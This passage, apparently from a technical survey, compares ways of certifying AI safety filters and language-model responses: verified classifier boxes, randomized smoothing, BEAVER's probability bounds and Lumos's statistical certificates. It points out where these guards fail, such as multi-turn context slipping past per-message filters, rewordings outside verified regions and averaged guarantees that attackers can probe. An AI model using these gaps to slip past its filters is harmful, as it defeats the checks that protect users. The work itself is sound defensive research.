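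Any message whose embedding falls in a verified box is then guaranteed to get the fixed reply, however large or unreliable the language model is. Checking whether the guarantee applies to a particular message only requires comparing the embedding's 30 coordinates with the box's limits.

The proof does not cover the encoder, so the embedding of a new question may fall outside every verified box, as most of the known rewordings did. The classifier may still label such a question correctly, but the evidence for this is ordinary test accuracy. The proofs also depend on the exact version of the encoder. Updating it changes the embeddings, so the boxes would have to be rebuilt and verified again.

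Another gap arises when a question's meaning depends on earlier messages. If a user writes "I'm a man" and then "And you?", a filter that processes one message at a time may not classify the second as a question about identity. The language model would then answer it, and no proof about the classifier can prevent the model from replying that it is human.

No deployment or end-to-end test of this design seems to have been published. The closest work is on the toxicity filters of Kezins and colleagues and the smoothed detectors described above, which also guard language models.

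Smoothing could also close part of the gap in the robot filter, because it treats the encoder and classifier as a single black box and so covers actual sentences. SAFER's synonym lists would suit short questions better than deletion would. But each message would need thousands of encoder runs, and the certificate would still not cover rewordings that change the sentence's structure.

### Guarantees about what a language model writes

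Two tools from 2025 verify a language model's responses instead of a classifier's labels. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes one fixed prompt and computes bounds on the probability that the response has a certain property, such as containing no private email address. A language model chooses each token at random, with probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can lead to both harmless and harmful responses.

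BEAVER keeps a tree of partial responses. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished one and runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. When a response is complete, a separate program called the oracle checks whether it has the property. Suppose the completed responses without an address have a total probability of 0.55, those with an address have 0.15, and the remaining 0.30 is unexplored. The probability of a response without an address then lies between 0.55 and 0.85. These limits involve no sampling error, and they remain valid if the search stops early. BEAVER includes the probability of unlikely tokens in the upper limit, whereas the bounded model checking of Gross and colleagues ignores those tokens.

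The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and responses of at most 32 tokens. Most prompts included instructions meant to provoke harmful output. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is provably below 90%. For toxic language, Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 prompts and provably safe on one, while Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142. The rest were undecided. On this task, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that sampled complete responses using the same amount of computation. For insecure code, it identified only 1.2 times as many. Each prompt took about two minutes to check.

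Local robustness requires the label to stay the same as the input varies, whereas BEAVER fixes the input and measures the spread of outputs. Its result no longer applies if the prompt changes by even one word. For a classifier that answers with a single token, one run of the model already gives the exact probability of every label, so BEAVER would add nothing, and covering all the rewordings would still be difficult. For toxicity, BEAVER uses Detoxify, itself a neural text classifier, as its oracle, so the proof inherits any mistakes Detoxify makes.

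*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. A user defines a graph whose nodes might be questions and whose edges connect related ones, and the program samples random paths through it to create conversations. The program then runs the model on independent samples, counts the acceptable responses, and computes a confidence interval for the share of acceptable responses across the distribution. For example, if 100 out of 100 sampled responses are acceptable, that share is at least 96.4% with 95% confidence.

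In one test, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. Lumos can also call BEAVER for each sampled prompt. Using both, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

Such a guarantee concerns an average, so the 96.4% in the example allows failures on 3.6% of prompts, and an attacker can look for those. Chaudhary and colleagues reply that some failures are inevitable in a huge space of inputs. They describe local robustness as a toy specification and statistical certification as the strongest guarantee attainable for real systems. Their argument is persuasive for open-ended conversation, where nobody can list all the harmless rewordings. It is too strong for classifiers, because smoothing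 gives a guarantee against every attack within a stated radius, although that radius is often only a few words.

### The guarantees side by side

| Guarantee | Model size | Changes covered | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over synonym swaps, Ye and colleagues | BERT, about 110 million parameters | Any listed synonym for every word | The lists preserve meaning, the system uses the vote, and the 1% error did not occur |
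| Vote over deletions, Huang and colleagues | RoBERTa-base, about 125 million parameters | Any word edits up to the radius | The edits should not change the label, the system uses the vote, and the 5% error did not occur |
| Smoothed safety filter, Delattre and colleagues | LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model | A few tokens and a small image change | A very low alarm threshold is acceptable, and the 1% error did not occur |
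| SmoothLLM, *Towards Realistic Guarantees* | Chatbots of any size | Attacks that random character changes usually break | New attacks are as fragile as the tested ones |
| Verified filter | 128 ReLUs behind a fixed encoder | Every vector in the verified boxes | The encoder maps the right sentences into the boxes |
| BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues | 4 to 70 billion parameters | None, because the prompt is fixed | The oracle is right, and the model runs with the tested settings |
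| Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues | Any model that answers prompts | An average over a chosen distribution of prompts | Real prompts follow that distribution, and the stated error did not occur |
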